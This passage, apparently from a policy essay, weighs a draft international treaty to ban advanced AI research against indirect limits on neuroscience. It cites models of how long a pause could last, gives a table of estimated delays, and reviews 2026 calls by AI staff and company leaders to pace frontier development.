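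Critics can also object that the line between banned and permitted research is unclear. A method that lets a medical model learn from a tenth of the usual data might also work for a general one. Scher and colleagues would leave such cases to the Research Controls division, much as an American agency decides daily what counts as a nuclear secret. The approved list of training methods would give engineers a clear answer, but a theorist with a new idea would have to ask the division and might learn that the work already done on it was illegal.

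Rival states may refuse to join or may cheat. The draft offers members access to AI chips and threatens others with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or air strikes on their data centres. That last threat is hard to believe against a country with nuclear weapons. Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful about the incentives. Suppose a country sees a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. It will race if it expects its rival to, but may well prefer to wait if it expects its rival to wait. Both governments can then keep an agreement out of self-interest as long as each can see that the other is complying, although a leader who doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless.

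Even between willing partners, a pause may not last long. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause frontier AI while computing power keeps growing. With each month that passes, a country that cheats can overtake the paused frontier faster, which leaves the other less time to respond. In his worked example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months, or 25.5 if both countries also do verified safety research. These figures come from one set of assumptions, but they are far short of decades. The draft would let the Executive Council cap chip production, which should make cooperation sustainable for longer.

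The ban could also stop research that makes AI safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers devised partly for safety, also improved general-purpose AI and might well have been illegal under such a ban. Scher and colleagues would exempt safety evaluations and could class other safety work as controlled rather than prohibited. They would also accept slower safety research in exchange for much more time. If the treaty halved the speed of safety research but delayed superintelligence from 5 years away to 20, researchers would still complete twice as much safety work before it arrived (10 years' worth instead of 5). The extra time would not be enough if alignment can be solved only by studying more capable systems than the treaty allows.

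### How the delays compare

The table applies the earlier model of slower progress to a capability five years away. The rows on brain research include a two-year lag, while the limits on AI itself take effect immediately. The table assumes everyone complies, the limits stay in force, and no rival path succeeds.

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| NIH stops funding monkey brain research | 2.5–5 days |
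| The whole world ends neuroscience relevant to AI | about 5 weeks |
| The largest training runs stop growing | about 6.6 years |
| The same, and algorithmic progress halves | about 18 years |
| The same, and algorithmic progress falls by 90% | more than a century |

The last figure effectively means that the treaty would fail for some other reason first. But the table shows why Scher and colleagues insist on restricting research as well as chips, and why a direct limit that works badly could still achieve far more than a perfect indirect one.

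### The calls of 2026

When MIRI published the draft, few people inside AI companies openly supported slowing down. On 28 July 2026, however, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent the American government a letter requesting support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked for the ability to slow AI, which is a much smaller request than a ban.

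Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that the United States could start slowing AI on its own. Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If that is right, an American slowdown would shrink the lead less than people often assume, although the United States could still lose it if the slowdown were long.

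Company leaders followed their staff in September, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down and other major developers backed him. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also proposed a federal law letting regulators block the release of a model they found too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders replied by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people.

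One company delayed its own model by six weeks without closing any laboratories, which is slightly longer than ending all relevant neuroscience would delay advanced AI. But advanced AI will arrive no later if a rival builds it first. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company loses customers, investors and researchers for every week it waits. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

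Governments have been less willing to slow AI. White found policymakers divided over Amodei's first appeal in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China was calling the campaign a "Cold War tactic". President Trump opposes both pacing and binding rules. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, but overriding a veto takes 67 and 290, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. That month, countries also extended UN talks on weapons that choose their own targets by two years, without committing to binding limits. Campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) blamed military powers, including Russia and the United States.

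### What is left for indirect limits

If a limit on brain research were adopted in early 2027 and took two years to affect AI, it would begin to slow AI only in early 2029, when Trump's term ends. By then a new president might support limits on AI itself, so the veto may not be a good reason for someone who wants a delay to return to the indirect route.

Indirect limits once had the advantage of attracting people who didn't care about AI risk, but limits on AI companies can now attract them too. Wiblin thinks Congress might require companies to protect their models from Chinese spies before training more powerful ones. A senator could support such a rule purely for national security, and it might slow frontier training immediately. Wiblin also thinks some measures already popular in both parties could win 70 to 90 votes in the Senate. Four in five Americans say they want safety rules even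 if these slow AI down, so campaigners concerned about AI have little reason to focus on research involving monkeys or embryos instead.

If governments stopped mainstream AI, restrictions on other fields would become useful again, because some developers would turn to brain-inspired designs or untracked chips. But an ethics committee would be the wrong body to impose these restrictions, because it would judge how a laboratory treated its animals or donors. The treaty's division would instead judge whether the results could lead to superintelligence, so it could leave the rest of neuroscience unrestricted.
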